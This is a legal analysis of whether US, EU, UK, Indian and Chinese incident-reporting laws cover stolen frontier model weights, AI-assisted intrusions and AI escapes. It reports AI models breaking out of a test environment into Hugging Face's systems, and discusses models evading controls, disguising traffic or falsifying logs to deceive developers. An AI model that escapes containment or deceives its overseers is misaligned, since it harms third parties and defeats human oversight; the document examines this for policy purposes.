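The filing may contain little detail. It must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact on the company. The SEC dropped a proposed requirement to state whether data had been compromised, and did not adopt a suggestion that companies should always disclose losses of intellectual property. It also let companies leave out technical detail that would hamper their response. A developer might say only that an intruder took "proprietary technology". That would be risky if the theft of the weights was the reason the incident was material, because companies can be liable for misleading statements in these filings.

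A developer that decides a theft is immaterial can still announce it voluntarily. The law firm Debevoise (2025) describes a May 2024 statement in which the head of the SEC division that handles company filings discouraged companies from using Item 1.05 for such announcements. They belong under Item 8.01, the optional heading for other events.

### The delay for national security

An 8-K is public, so whoever stole a model's weights can read it. Many commenters on the SEC's proposal feared that disclosure would alert attackers or attract new ones, and asked to delay it until they had contained the incident. The SEC replied that it no longer required technical details in the filing, and that investors' need for prompt information justified the remaining risk. It did add one exception, which lets a company delay disclosure for up to 30 days, then up to 30 more, if the Attorney General tells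 the SEC in writing that disclosure poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety. In extraordinary circumstances, a continuing risk to national security can justify up to 60 more days, for a total of 120. Any further delay would require an exemption from the SEC.

Under the Department of Justice's *Material Cybersecurity Incident Delay Determinations* (2023), permission to delay public disclosure depends on whether the disclosure would be dangerous, not on whether the incident itself is, so the theft of a frontier model would not automatically qualify. The department expects disclosure to pose such threats less often than the incidents do. A developer would have a good case for delay if investigators were secretly watching the server that held the stolen copy, or if the flaw the thief had used was still unpatched at other laboratories. Saying only that the model was powerful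 would make a weak case.

A company that wants a delay has to tell the government what happened. The exception can therefore give the government an early, confidential warning that Item 1.05 does not otherwise require, but only when a company wants to postpone its announcement.

### Intrusions and escapes under the SEC rule

In the AI-run intrusion case, many hospitals have no duty to file because they have no shareholders. A listed hospital chain would have to file if the attack was material to the whole chain, but an intrusion at one of its many sites might not be material.

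The model's maker probably has nothing to report under Item 1.05, though the answer is slightly less clear than under CIRCIA. The criminal's prompts ran on the maker's servers, so the break-in was arguably "conducted through" its information systems. The definition also requires danger to "a registrant's" systems or information, and a lawyer could argue that the registrant could be a different listed company, such as the hospital chain. But Item 1.05 applies when the company filing the report "experiences" the incident, which leaves little room for that reading.

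The model-failure case fits the SEC's wording better than CIRCIA's. In reply to a commenter, the SEC said that an accidental occurrence is generally unauthorised, even with no confirmed malicious activity, so an incident can meet the definition even if nobody attacked the developer. The model's escape would also have to jeopardise the developer's own systems or information, which is likely if the model broke through internal security controls and doubtful if it only used an open network connection.

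Whether the escape is material depends mostly on what happens afterwards. *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Arámburo and Khanna, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation under consumer protection law, a group of states demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the breach, and OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. A listed company in that position would find it hard to call the incident immaterial. But these consequences came after the public had learned of the breach. A developer that had just found an escape nobody else knew about could reason that if it kept quiet, there would be no investigation and hence no material impact. The SEC's test includes impacts that are "reasonably likely", which should defeat this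 reasoning if the other company is likely to find out, but the test helps less when the other company may never notice.

### The pressure to repeal Item 1.05

The SEC opened the surrounding rules to revision in 2026 but appears to have left this one alone so far. In January its chair asked how to revise Regulation S-K, the main set of disclosure requirements, so that it brings out material information without compelling companies to disclose immaterial information. Comments were due by 13 April (Atkins, 2026, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). Five banking and securities associations responded in the *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (SIFMA, 2026). According to the legal site freewritings.law, they asked the SEC either to rescind both Item 1.05 and the annual disclosures about cyber risk, or to narrow them heavily and protect companies from liability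 for forward-looking statements. They argue, among other things, that no other risk has a separate disclosure requirement as prescriptive as the annual one.

The eCFR text of 16 June showed no amendment to the definitions since 2023. The SEC's November disclosure proposal, *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (SEC, 2026), is about pay. If the associations succeed, the United States will lose the duty that most clearly covers the theft of a listed developer's commercial weights.

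### Defence contracts

The Department of Defense imposes its reporting duty through a standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. A contractor must report a cyber incident through the department's online portal within 72 hours of discovering it. The contractor must also keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and hand over any malicious software it isolates. The clause also applies to subcontractors whose work involves the information it protects.

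The definition of a cyber incident covers actions taken through computer networks that have even a "potentially adverse effect" on a system or the information in it, so a contractor may have to report an intrusion before it can prove any damage. This definition is wider than CIRCIA's, which requires an actual impact.

The clause protects only certain information and systems. "Covered defense information" is unclassified information that the law or government policy requires someone to safeguard, such as technical data with a military use. It must also be connected to the contract, either because the department supplied and marked it or because the contractor developed, received or stored it to carry out the work. A developer that trains a general-purpose model with its own money for the commercial market has not produced covered defense information, however dangerous the model is. If the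 developer then trains a special version on controlled military data for the department, that version's weights could qualify.

Ordinary weights can also come under the clause if the developer keeps them on a "covered contractor information system", which is an unclassified system that processes, stores or transmits covered defence information. A compromise of that system would trigger the duty even if the intruder copied only the weights. Every system that holds covered defence information must meet demanding security standards, so contractors have a strong reason to keep it on a small separate network, and the weights will usually be stored elsewhere.

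The clause also covers incidents that affect a contractor's ability to provide "operationally critical support". An AI subscription is unlikely to qualify, because the term means services, such as airlift and logistics, that the government has designated as essential in a contingency.

Some developers that work for the department may not have accepted the clause. The department leaves it out of contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial items. The clause applies to "other transactions", which are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules, only if the parties write it in. In June 2025 the department used this type of agreement for a prototype deal with OpenAI worth up to $200 million.

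In the AI-run intrusion case, the clause requires no report unless the hospital is a defence contractor with covered information on the affected system. In the model-failure case, the developer's test environment is probably outside any covered system. But if the model entered a defence contractor's covered system, that contractor would have to report within 72 hours, even if it could not tell that the intruder was a model.

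### Federal cloud services

FedRAMP is the programme through which the federal government approves the security of cloud services. A provider with an approved service must report suspected and confirmed incidents within one hour of identifying them. The duty applies when an incident causes an actual or potential loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the service or in the data it handles. It covers only what is inside the "authorisation boundary", the set of systems the government has assessed.

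Because of this boundary, whether FedRAMP requires a report of stolen weights depends on which copy was taken. A provider running a model for federal customers needs a copy of the weights on its servers, and in an approved service that copy will normally be inside the boundary. An intruder who takes it has compromised the service, and the provider has an hour to report. If the intruder takes an identical copy from the developer's research computers, which are outside the boundary, FedRAMP requires no report. When a large cloud company hosts the model for the government, that company must report, and the developer may have no FedRAMP duty of its own.

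A hospital's network is not an approved federal cloud service, so the rules don't cover the AI-run intrusion unless the criminal also compromised such a service during the attack. They also don't cover an escape during testing if the developer tests its models outside its government service, as it normally would.

### State data breach laws

Every American state has a law requiring organisations to notify people whose personal information has been breached. California passed the first in 2002, and the definitions in its current version show why these laws don't cover stolen weights. It defines a breach as the unauthorised acquisition of computerised data that compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information. Personal information means either a person's name together with a sensitive item such as a Social Security number, medical information or biometric data,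 or a login name together with the password or security answer that opens the account.

The best argument that California's breach law covers model weights is that, although weights are only numbers, models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, so a thief might be able to extract personal details from a stolen copy. Since 2025, the state's general privacy law has recognised that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting" it, but the legislature did not add this wording to the breach law's separate, narrower definition. A developer would have to notify people only if it had reason to believe that the weights contained the items listed in that definition about identifiable Californians, in a form that the thief had acquired, and few developers would volunteer that conclusion.

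A thief who breaks in to steal model weights may also take staff records or customers' passwords. The developer would then have to notify the people affected within 30 days of discovering the breach, though it could take longer if police asked it to wait or if it needed time to determine the breach's scope. The notice would list the kinds of personal information taken but would not have to mention the weights.

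The AI-run intrusion case fits these laws well if patient records leave the hospital. Federal health privacy rules also require the hospital to notify affected patients within 60 days of discovering the breach, and to notify prominent media if it involves more than 500 residents of a state, as the SEC noted when it checked its own rule for conflicts. The hospital must also inform the federal health department. These notices concern the patients' data and don't have to state whether the attacker used AI. The model's maker has no duty to the patients under these laws because it never held their records.

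In the model-failure case, the other company must notify people if the model acquired their personal information. California's law refers to acquisition by an "unauthorized person", and a model is not a person. That wording should make little difference if the data ended up in logs on the developer's computers, because the developer is legally a person and was not authorized to have it. If the model read only source code or credentials belonging to machines, the company would not have to give notice.

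### The federal reports on weight protection that ended in 2025

For a short time, the federal government asked developers directly about their weights. President Biden's October 2023 Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning very capable models that could seriously threaten security or public safety. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report who owned and possessed the weights, what physical and cyber security measures protected them, and the results of adversarial safety tests.

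Commerce ran a pilot survey in 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. A company would have had to notify the department each quarter if it was training such a model or planned to do so within six months. Commerce would then have sent the company questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

The proposal would have required reports on a regular schedule, and no event would have triggered one. If a thief had copied a developer's weights the day after the developer filed, no special report would have been due. Commerce might have learned of the theft the next quarter, from an answer about who possessed the weights or how the company was protecting them, if its questions had been precise enough. If a model had escaped during testing, the escape might have appeared in the safety test results after a similar delay. The proposal did not cover a criminal's use of a finished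 model against a hospital. The advantage of regular reports was that Commerce would have known in advance which companies held the most dangerous models and how well they guarded them, which it could not learn from a report of a single incident.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his new AI policy. Commerce never finalized its proposal.

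## The text of cyber and data laws in the EU, the UK and Asia

Unlike the American duties described so far, an EU regulation of 2024 lists the theft of trade secrets as a trigger for reporting, and a frontier developer's weights are a very valuable trade secret. The harder question in Europe is whether the developer is covered at all, because EU cyber law applies to listed types of organisation, such as cloud providers and search engines, which do not include AI developers. Much of the world has a similar problem. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions outside the United States and China, and found that reporting duties for AI use channels borrowed from older regimes, and so apply to whoever those regimes already covered.

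### NIS2 and its three deadlines

*Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), usually called NIS2, is the EU's general cyber law. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in 18 critical sectors, including health, energy and transport.

A covered entity reports a significant incident to its national incident response team or regulator in three stages. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, it sends an early warning that indicates whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a first assessment of the severity and impact. The final report, due within a month of that assessment, must give the likely root cause or type of threat. Reporting does not itself increase the entity's liability, and the authorities must reply to the early warning, within 24 hours if possible.

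NIS2 defines an incident as any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. This definition does not require an attacker. It also has no equivalent of the phrase "without lawful authority" in CIRCIA, where that wording makes it hard to classify a developer's own model as an intruder. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe operational disruption or financial loss for the entity, or considerable damage to other people or organisations. NIS2 defines near misses separately, and companies can choose whether to report them.

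### Which services bring a developer under NIS2

A developer is most likely to be covered as a cloud provider. NIS2 defines cloud computing as on-demand access to "a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". *Digital infrastructure, digital services and ICT services*, from Finland's cyber agency NCSC-FI, quotes the directive's explanation that these resources include applications, and that software sold as an online service counts as cloud computing. Developers sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets customers' programs send prompts and receive answers. An API customer can buy more capacity without speaking to anyone and shares the hardware with other customers, so the service fits the definition well. A consumer chatbot fits less well because its users don't administer any computing resources.

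A chatbot that searches the web may instead count as an online search engine. In August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT was a "very large online search engine" under the EU's law on online platforms. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI had treated ChatGPT as a search engine in its transparency reports since 2024. The designation doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is a search engine under NIS2, which takes its definition from a different regulation. But the two definitions are very similar, and OpenAI would struggle to argue that ChatGPT met only one of them.

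A laboratory with no public product might be a "research organisation", which NIS2 defines as an entity whose primary goal is applied research for commercial use. It would then have to report significant incidents, but only under the general test, because the more detailed regulation on trade secrets does not cover research organisations. Owning a data centre does not bring a developer under NIS2 if the developer uses it only for its own work.

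A developer based outside the EU can still be covered. A cloud or search provider that offers services in the EU without an establishment there must appoint a representative in one of the EU countries it serves.

### Trade secrets as a trigger

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets out which incidents are significant for cloud providers, data centres, search engines and several other digital businesses. An incident qualifies if it "has caused or is capable of causing the exfiltration of trade secrets" belonging to the company. It also qualifies if the direct financial loss could exceed €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

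EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and whose holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unpublished frontier weights easily meet the first two conditions. They should normally meet the third, since the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to protect them from theft, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. Published weights are not secret, so copying them would not count as trade secret theft.

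The words "capable of causing" matter because a developer often cannot prove that an intruder copied anything. If someone gained access to the server that held the weights, the developer would have to report the incident even if its logs did not show a download. But the access itself must have compromised something, so a blocked attempt would still be only a near miss.

The developer could argue that it need not report the theft because NIS2 requires reports of incidents with a significant impact on the company's services, and copying weights from a research computer does not affect a search engine. This argument is weak because the regulation lists trade secrets as a separate criterion from disruption. The developer could also argue that the stolen secret did not belong to the covered entity. According to ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*, an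 Irish subsidiary provides ChatGPT to users in most of Europe. The ownership argument would be available if that subsidiary is the covered entity but its American parent controls the weights. The financial test might still apply, since the subsidiary could lose revenue.

Distillation probably doesn't meet the trade secret criterion, because the distiller never copies the secret file.

The regulation also limits how long a developer can wait before the 24 hours start. A company counts as aware of a significant incident once an initial assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty" that one has occurred. It must make that assessment promptly after it notices something suspicious or an outsider, such as a customer or a journalist, alerts it to a possible incident.

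### The cloud company that hosts the weights

If a developer rents computers from a cloud company, that company may have to report too. The trade secret criterion doesn't apply to the cloud company because the weights belong to its customer. But it must report if a suspected malicious act compromises the confidentiality of stored data "related to the provision of a cloud computing service", regardless of how many users are affected. The same rule applies to data centres.

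The weights are stored on the cloud service, so a thief who broke into the provider's systems would trigger this duty. It is less clear whether the duty applies if the thief logged in with a password stolen from the developer. The cloud company could argue that its service worked correctly, and it might not notice the theft. It also may not know that the stolen file is a frontier model, so its report could describe the incident as a compromised customer account.

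### Enforcement depends on Ireland

NIS2 is a directive, so companies have to comply only after their government puts it into national law. Cloud and search providers normally answer to a single EU country, the one where they make most of their decisions about cyber risk. If they make those decisions outside the EU, they answer to the EU country where they carry out cyber operations or, failing that, the one where they have the most staff. For OpenAI, that country may well be Ireland.

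Ireland missed the October 2024 deadline for adopting NIS2. In July 2026 the Commission referred Ireland, France, Spain and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice (Kitson, 2026, *Ireland faces EU financial sanctions over NIS2 delay*). The Irish government did not publish its bill until 2 December (Irish Legal News, *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published*). The regulation on trade secrets applies directly throughout the EU, but it only defines which incidents are "significant" and relies on national law for the duty to report them. A developer under Irish jurisdiction therefore has no enforceable NIS2 duty there yet. Ireland's older rules cover cloud providers and search engines, but they require a report only if the incident has a substantial impact on the service.

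In countries that have adopted NIS2, the developer in the stolen-weights case must report the theft within 24 hours if it counts as a cloud or search provider. A hospital must report the AI-run intrusion if it could cause severe disruption or considerable harm, but the model's developer doesn't have to report it because the developer has suffered no incident.

In the model-failure case, the other company must report if it is covered and the intrusion is significant. The developer may have to report as well. If the model took credentials while escaping, it compromised confidential data, and the response could easily cost more than €500,000, because staff time, forensic work and lost revenue all count under the regulation. NIS2 could therefore require a report of an escape even if it caused no outage and no criminal was involved.

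### Personal data breaches without a human attacker

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also has a reporting duty, and the UK kept almost the same text after leaving the EU. Both define a personal data breach as a breach of security leading to the "accidental or unlawful" loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it. The law firm HSF Kramer, writing after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, explains that this definition depends on the security failure and its consequences and has never required a human attacker. An AI agent that reads customer records without permission has therefore caused a breach, even if nobody instructed it to read them.

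The duty to report falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. It must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It can send the authority any missing details later. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected.

### Whether stolen weights contain personal data

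Regulators have disagreed about whether weights that have memorised training data contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data, because training breaks text into fragments and records only statistical relationships between them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view in Opinion 28/2024. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting that data from the model or obtaining it through prompts is insignificant.

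Under the Board's test, a model that was safe to offer as a service might contain extractable personal data once someone steals it. Unlike a customer, a thief can examine the model directly and try to extract data as often as they like.

Even on this view, the developer would have to notify the authority only if the theft posed a risk to people. The developer could often reasonably argue that it did not, because memorised data is difficult to extract and most of it was already on the public web. This makes the GDPR an unreliable way for a government to learn about stolen weights. A notification would also go to a privacy regulator and describe the risk to people in the training data, and it might not mention the model's value to a criminal.

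Regulators enforce these deadlines. Ireland's authority fined Twitter €450,000 in 2020 for reporting a breach late and documenting it poorly. In 2024, Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million for several violations, including failing to notify the authority of a 2023 breach that exposed some ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI challenged the decision, so it is not settled precedent.

Under the GDPR and UK GDPR, a developer must report stolen weights only if they contain extractable personal data and the theft puts people at risk. A hospital must report the AI-run intrusion if the criminal reached patient records, but the model's developer has no duty to report because the hospital controlled the records. In the model-failure case, the other company must report if the model reached personal data and this puts people at risk. The developer has a separate duty if the model also reached personal data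 in the developer's own systems.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates hardware and software products rather than the organisations that use them. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, as Slaughter and May noted that day, though most of the Act applies only from December 2027. A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that someone is actively exploiting, and any severe incident affecting the product's security, such as an attacker using the manufacturer's update system to spread malicious code.

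For both incidents and vulnerabilities, the manufacturer sends a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The final report is due within a month of that notification for an incident, or within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability. The reports go through a single online platform to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cyber agency.

Whether the Act covers a model depends on how the developer supplies it. A model that people use only through a website is a service, which the EU left to NIS2. But the phone apps and coding tools that many developers also offer for users to install are products. The Act treats remote processing as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for the remote software and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. A coding tool that sends every request to a model on the developer's servers cannot work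 without that model, so the hosted model is probably part of the product.

It is less clear whether the Act covers a downloadable model. The Act defines software as computer code, while weights are numbers that code uses to produce an answer. A company that sells weights packaged with the program that runs them is probably selling software. A company that releases only the weights could more easily argue that it is not, although customers would use the file in much the same way. The Act also exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially, which could exclude some open-weight models.

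Even if the developer supplies a covered product, it would have to report a theft of its weights only if the theft affected the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or could lead to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems. Breaking into the servers behind the coding tool to steal the weights might meet this test, but copying the same weights from a research computer probably would not.

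In the AI-run intrusion case, if the criminal's model found an unknown flaw in the hospital's software, the Act would require the software's maker to report the flaw once the maker had reliable evidence of the attack. The government would then learn of the flaw, but not necessarily that an AI had found it. The AI's maker would have to report only if the criminal had exploited a vulnerability in the AI product itself. Some security researchers would call a prompt that defeats a model's refusals a vulnerability, but the Act does not settle whether it is one.

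The Act's wording makes reporting less likely in the model-failure case. According to HSF Kramer, OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw in a third party's software. The Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a "malicious actor" has used without the system owner's permission. A model trying to do well on a test is not obviously malicious, so the software's maker could argue that it had nothing to report. The model's developer would have its own duty to report only if the escape also affected the security of one of its products.

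The Act has no enforcement record yet. It allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for failing to report, but the article on fines does not apply until December 2027.

### The proposed single portal

A serious intrusion at a developer could require reports under NIS2, the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act, each with its own form. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "single-entry point", run by ENISA, where companies could file reports under several EU laws at once. The portal would build on the Cyber Resilience Act's platform and pass each report to the authorities entitled to receive it. It would not change who has to report under NIS2.

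But the same proposal would weaken the GDPR duty. Companies would have to notify authorities only of breaches likely to cause a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so. Few developers would conclude that memorised data in stolen weights posed a high risk, so the proposal would end most GDPR reports of weight theft.

### The United Kingdom

The UK still uses its 2018 Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, which implemented the EU's earlier cyber directive. They cover operators of essential services, cloud providers, online marketplaces and search engines. The last three report to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which is also the data protection authority. *OpenAI's cybersecurity is probably regulated by NIS*, a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, argues that ChatGPT is a search engine under these rules because it can search the web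 in response to a prompt and return links. The post describes Anthropic as a less clear case because Claude could not browse the web at the time, though it now can. Anthropic's API might also be a cloud service, since the ICO's *Digital service providers* includes software sold as a service in that category.

Being covered would make little difference if weights were stolen, because the regulations require a report only when an incident has a substantial impact on the provision of the service, and secretly copying a file has no such impact.

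The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update these rules. As introduced in November 2025, it extended them to data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. It also set deadlines of 24 hours for a first report and 72 hours for a full one, and extended the reporting duty to some incidents that are likely to have a significant impact but have not yet had one. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and on 28 November it described the bill as still going through Parliament.

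The bill as introduced did not make AI developers a regulated category. On 19 October, the government tabled an amendment on AI. The amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents occur and prevent them from happening again, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. It could lead to a reporting duty on developers, but ministers would still have to decide who must report and what. In November, a House of Lords committee urged ministers to widen the scope of cyber regulation and give regulators enough resources to enforce it, according to Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*.

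The NIS Regulations probably do not currently require a report of stolen weights. In the AI-run intrusion, the hospital's operator must report the attack if the regulations cover the operator and the attack significantly affects its services, but the model's maker does not have to. The regulations cover the model-failure case only if the other company is regulated and its service suffers. The bill could cover more of these incidents, especially if the weights are in a regulated data centre, but its duties have not begun, so it has no enforcement record.

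### India's six-hour rule

India has one of the shortest reporting deadlines and one of the few general cyber rules that mention AI. In April 2022 its national response team, CERT-In, issued directions requiring companies, data centres, online intermediaries and government bodies to report listed incidents within six hours of noticing them or being told about them. The list includes unauthorised access, data breaches and data leaks. It also includes attacks and "malicious/suspicious activities" affecting systems, servers, software or applications related to artificial intelligence and machine learning.

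CERT-In later published an FAQ that limited the six-hour duty to more serious events, such as severe intrusions into public infrastructure, data breaches and incidents that threaten people's safety. It also explained there that the directions apply to foreign companies that serve users in India. It is less certain that an American developer would have to report to CERT-In a theft from servers in Texas that affected no Indian users.

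A covered developer would clearly have to report the theft of its weights, both as a data breach and as an attack on an AI system. The directions do not require the theft to interrupt a service or expose personal data. An Indian hospital would have to report the AI-run intrusion. The model's maker probably would not, because the AI entry concerns activity that affects AI systems, and the criminal's activity affected the hospital.

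The same entry fits the model-failure case well. A model that breaks out of its test environment is suspicious activity affecting the developer's own AI systems, and the text does not require that a human or an outsider caused it. But CERT-In wrote the entry before anyone had seen such an escape, and could read it more narrowly.

Failing to comply can lead to a year in prison, a fine of up to 10 million rupees (a little over $100,000), or both. There is little public evidence of prosecutions for late reports, so it is hard to tell how many companies follow the rule. Industry groups objected in 2022 that six hours was too short to find out what had happened. A frontier developer would probably have to file before it knew whether its weights had been stolen.

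### China's reporting measures

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has required network operators in the country to report serious incidents since 1 November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report, and most other companies have four. They must send a fuller report within 30 days of finishing their response. The measures cover incidents caused by attacks, human error, and faults in hardware or software, so an incident can qualify without a human attacker.

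The measures sort incidents into four grades of severity, and companies must report the top three. Data theft reaches the lowest reportable grade if it exposes the personal information of more than a million people, causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000), or seriously threatens national security or social stability. A Chinese developer whose unpublished weights were stolen would probably have to report the theft on national security grounds if the authorities considered the model strategically important. It is less certain that the theft would meet the financial threshold, because the direct loss is hard to determine when the company still has the original file.

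China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI add a duty that the EU, UK and Indian cyber rules lack. A provider of a public AI service that discovers a user is using it for illegal activity must restrict or stop the service, keep records and report to the authorities. In the AI-run intrusion case, the model's maker would have to report its customer if it noticed the crime. The hospital would report separately if the attack was serious enough. The government could then compare the victim's account with the prompts that produced the attack.

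This duty does not cover the model-failure case, because the generative AI measures exclude models that a company is developing but has not offered to the public. Under the general incident rules, the developer would have to report an escape only if it caused enough damage to reach a reportable grade. The same test would apply to the other company.

China increased the penalties in its Cybersecurity Law from January 2026, and its reporting measures provide for heavier punishment if a late or concealed report leads to serious harm. Chinese regulators publicise only selected cases, so outsiders cannot tell how often AI companies report incidents or crimes by their customers.

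## The text of AI-specific laws in US states and the EU

Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU directly require companies that develop frontier models to report incidents. A developer therefore doesn't have to work out whether it counts as a cloud provider or a search engine, as it does under the EU's cyber law. The main difficulty is that the three states require a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. The EU's AI Act also defines incidents by the harm they cause, but a code of practice that most of the large Western developers have signed explicitly lists the exfiltration of weights.

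### Who California's law covers

The oldest of the state laws is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Because the test is based on computation, not sales, a laboratory with no product can be a frontier developer, and an incident involving an unreleased model can count.

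Every frontier developer must report, but SB 53 penalises only "large" ones, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenues. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of that size, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A start-up that trained a frontier model and concealed an incident would break the law but not face this penalty.

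### Four kinds of critical safety incident

A developer must report only a "critical safety incident". SB 53 lists four kinds:

1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or exfiltrates them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

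The provision on weights is broad in every respect except that it requires an injury. It covers unauthorised access, so nobody has to prove that the intruder copied anything, and the intruder does not have to be an outsider. But nobody gets hurt in the stolen-weights case, so the provision does not require the developer to report the theft. If the thief later used the copy to injure someone, the theft would become reportable, but the developer would have to discover that the injury came from its own model, and the thief would hold most of the evidence.

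Catastrophic risk has a long definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
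- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

If no one is injured, the theft of weights by a human does not fit this definition, because the model itself has not done anything. A lawyer would have a stronger argument if a model copied its own weights to an outside server, since the model would have evaded its developer's control. SB 53 counts intangible property, and the weights of a leading model could be worth more than a billion dollars. Even then, the developer would still have the original file, so it is debatable whether it would have lost any property. The law also excludes a fall in the value of a company's shares, which removes one obvious way of valuing the loss.

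The model-failure case involves no physical harm, so the provision on loss of control doesn't apply. The provision on deception might, because it is the only one that requires no harm. That would depend on whether the model deceived its developer. A model that found a software flaw and used it to reach the internet has got around its controls, but perhaps without deceiving anyone. If the model disguised its traffic or falsified its logs, the case for reporting is much stronger.

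The exception for evaluations covers deceptive behaviour only if the evaluation was designed to elicit that behaviour. A test of hacking skill is designed to elicit hacking, so a developer whose model deceived it during such a test should not be able to rely on the exception. The developer could still dispute that catastrophic risk had increased. An unsupervised break-in at another company is some evidence of an increase, because the law includes unsupervised cyberattacks among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. But the developer could reply that nothing in the incident suggested harm on the scale of 50 deaths or a billion dollars.

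The AI-run intrusion case fits none of the four provisions well. The criminal did not access the weights, and the model did what its user asked, which people would not normally call loss of control. The criminal's directions might count as human oversight, and damage at one hospital is unlikely to reach a billion dollars. The model's maker would therefore probably have no duty to report the attack, even if it caused a patient's death.

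### How the injury requirement got there

California's legislators narrowed the reporting trigger with an amendment that limited some categories of critical safety incident "to those that actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

An early version of New York's bill, from the State Senate, had a broader trigger. It would have required developers to report the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights within 72 hours if the event provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from a model's largely autonomous criminal conduct. The list of reportable events also included unauthorised use of a model and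 a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user". All three test cases resemble something on that list, though the developer would still have had to judge whether the risk had increased. That judgement would be easiest for stolen weights, at least if the developer's own tests had found the model dangerous.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions contain a second, wider definition of a critical safety incident. Under this definition, a theft of weights counts if it results in death, injury or "damage to, or loss of, property", even if the model is not a frontier model. The definition determines which employees the provisions protect, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. It does not widen the duty to report.

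SB 53 might not protect an employee in that group who told the Attorney General about an unreported theft. It protects disclosures about violations of the law, but a developer does not violate the reporting duty by not reporting a theft that caused no injuries. The employee would need reasonable cause to believe something else, such as that the developer's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law might also protect the employee.

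### Deadlines, contents and confidentiality in California

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The shorter, 24-hour deadline applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. If a developer learns that a terrorist group has stolen its weights and is about to use them, the danger is imminent, but the theft does not meet the definition until someone is injured. The deadline therefore matters mainly when someone has already been hurt and others might be, or when a deceptive model is about to cause harm.

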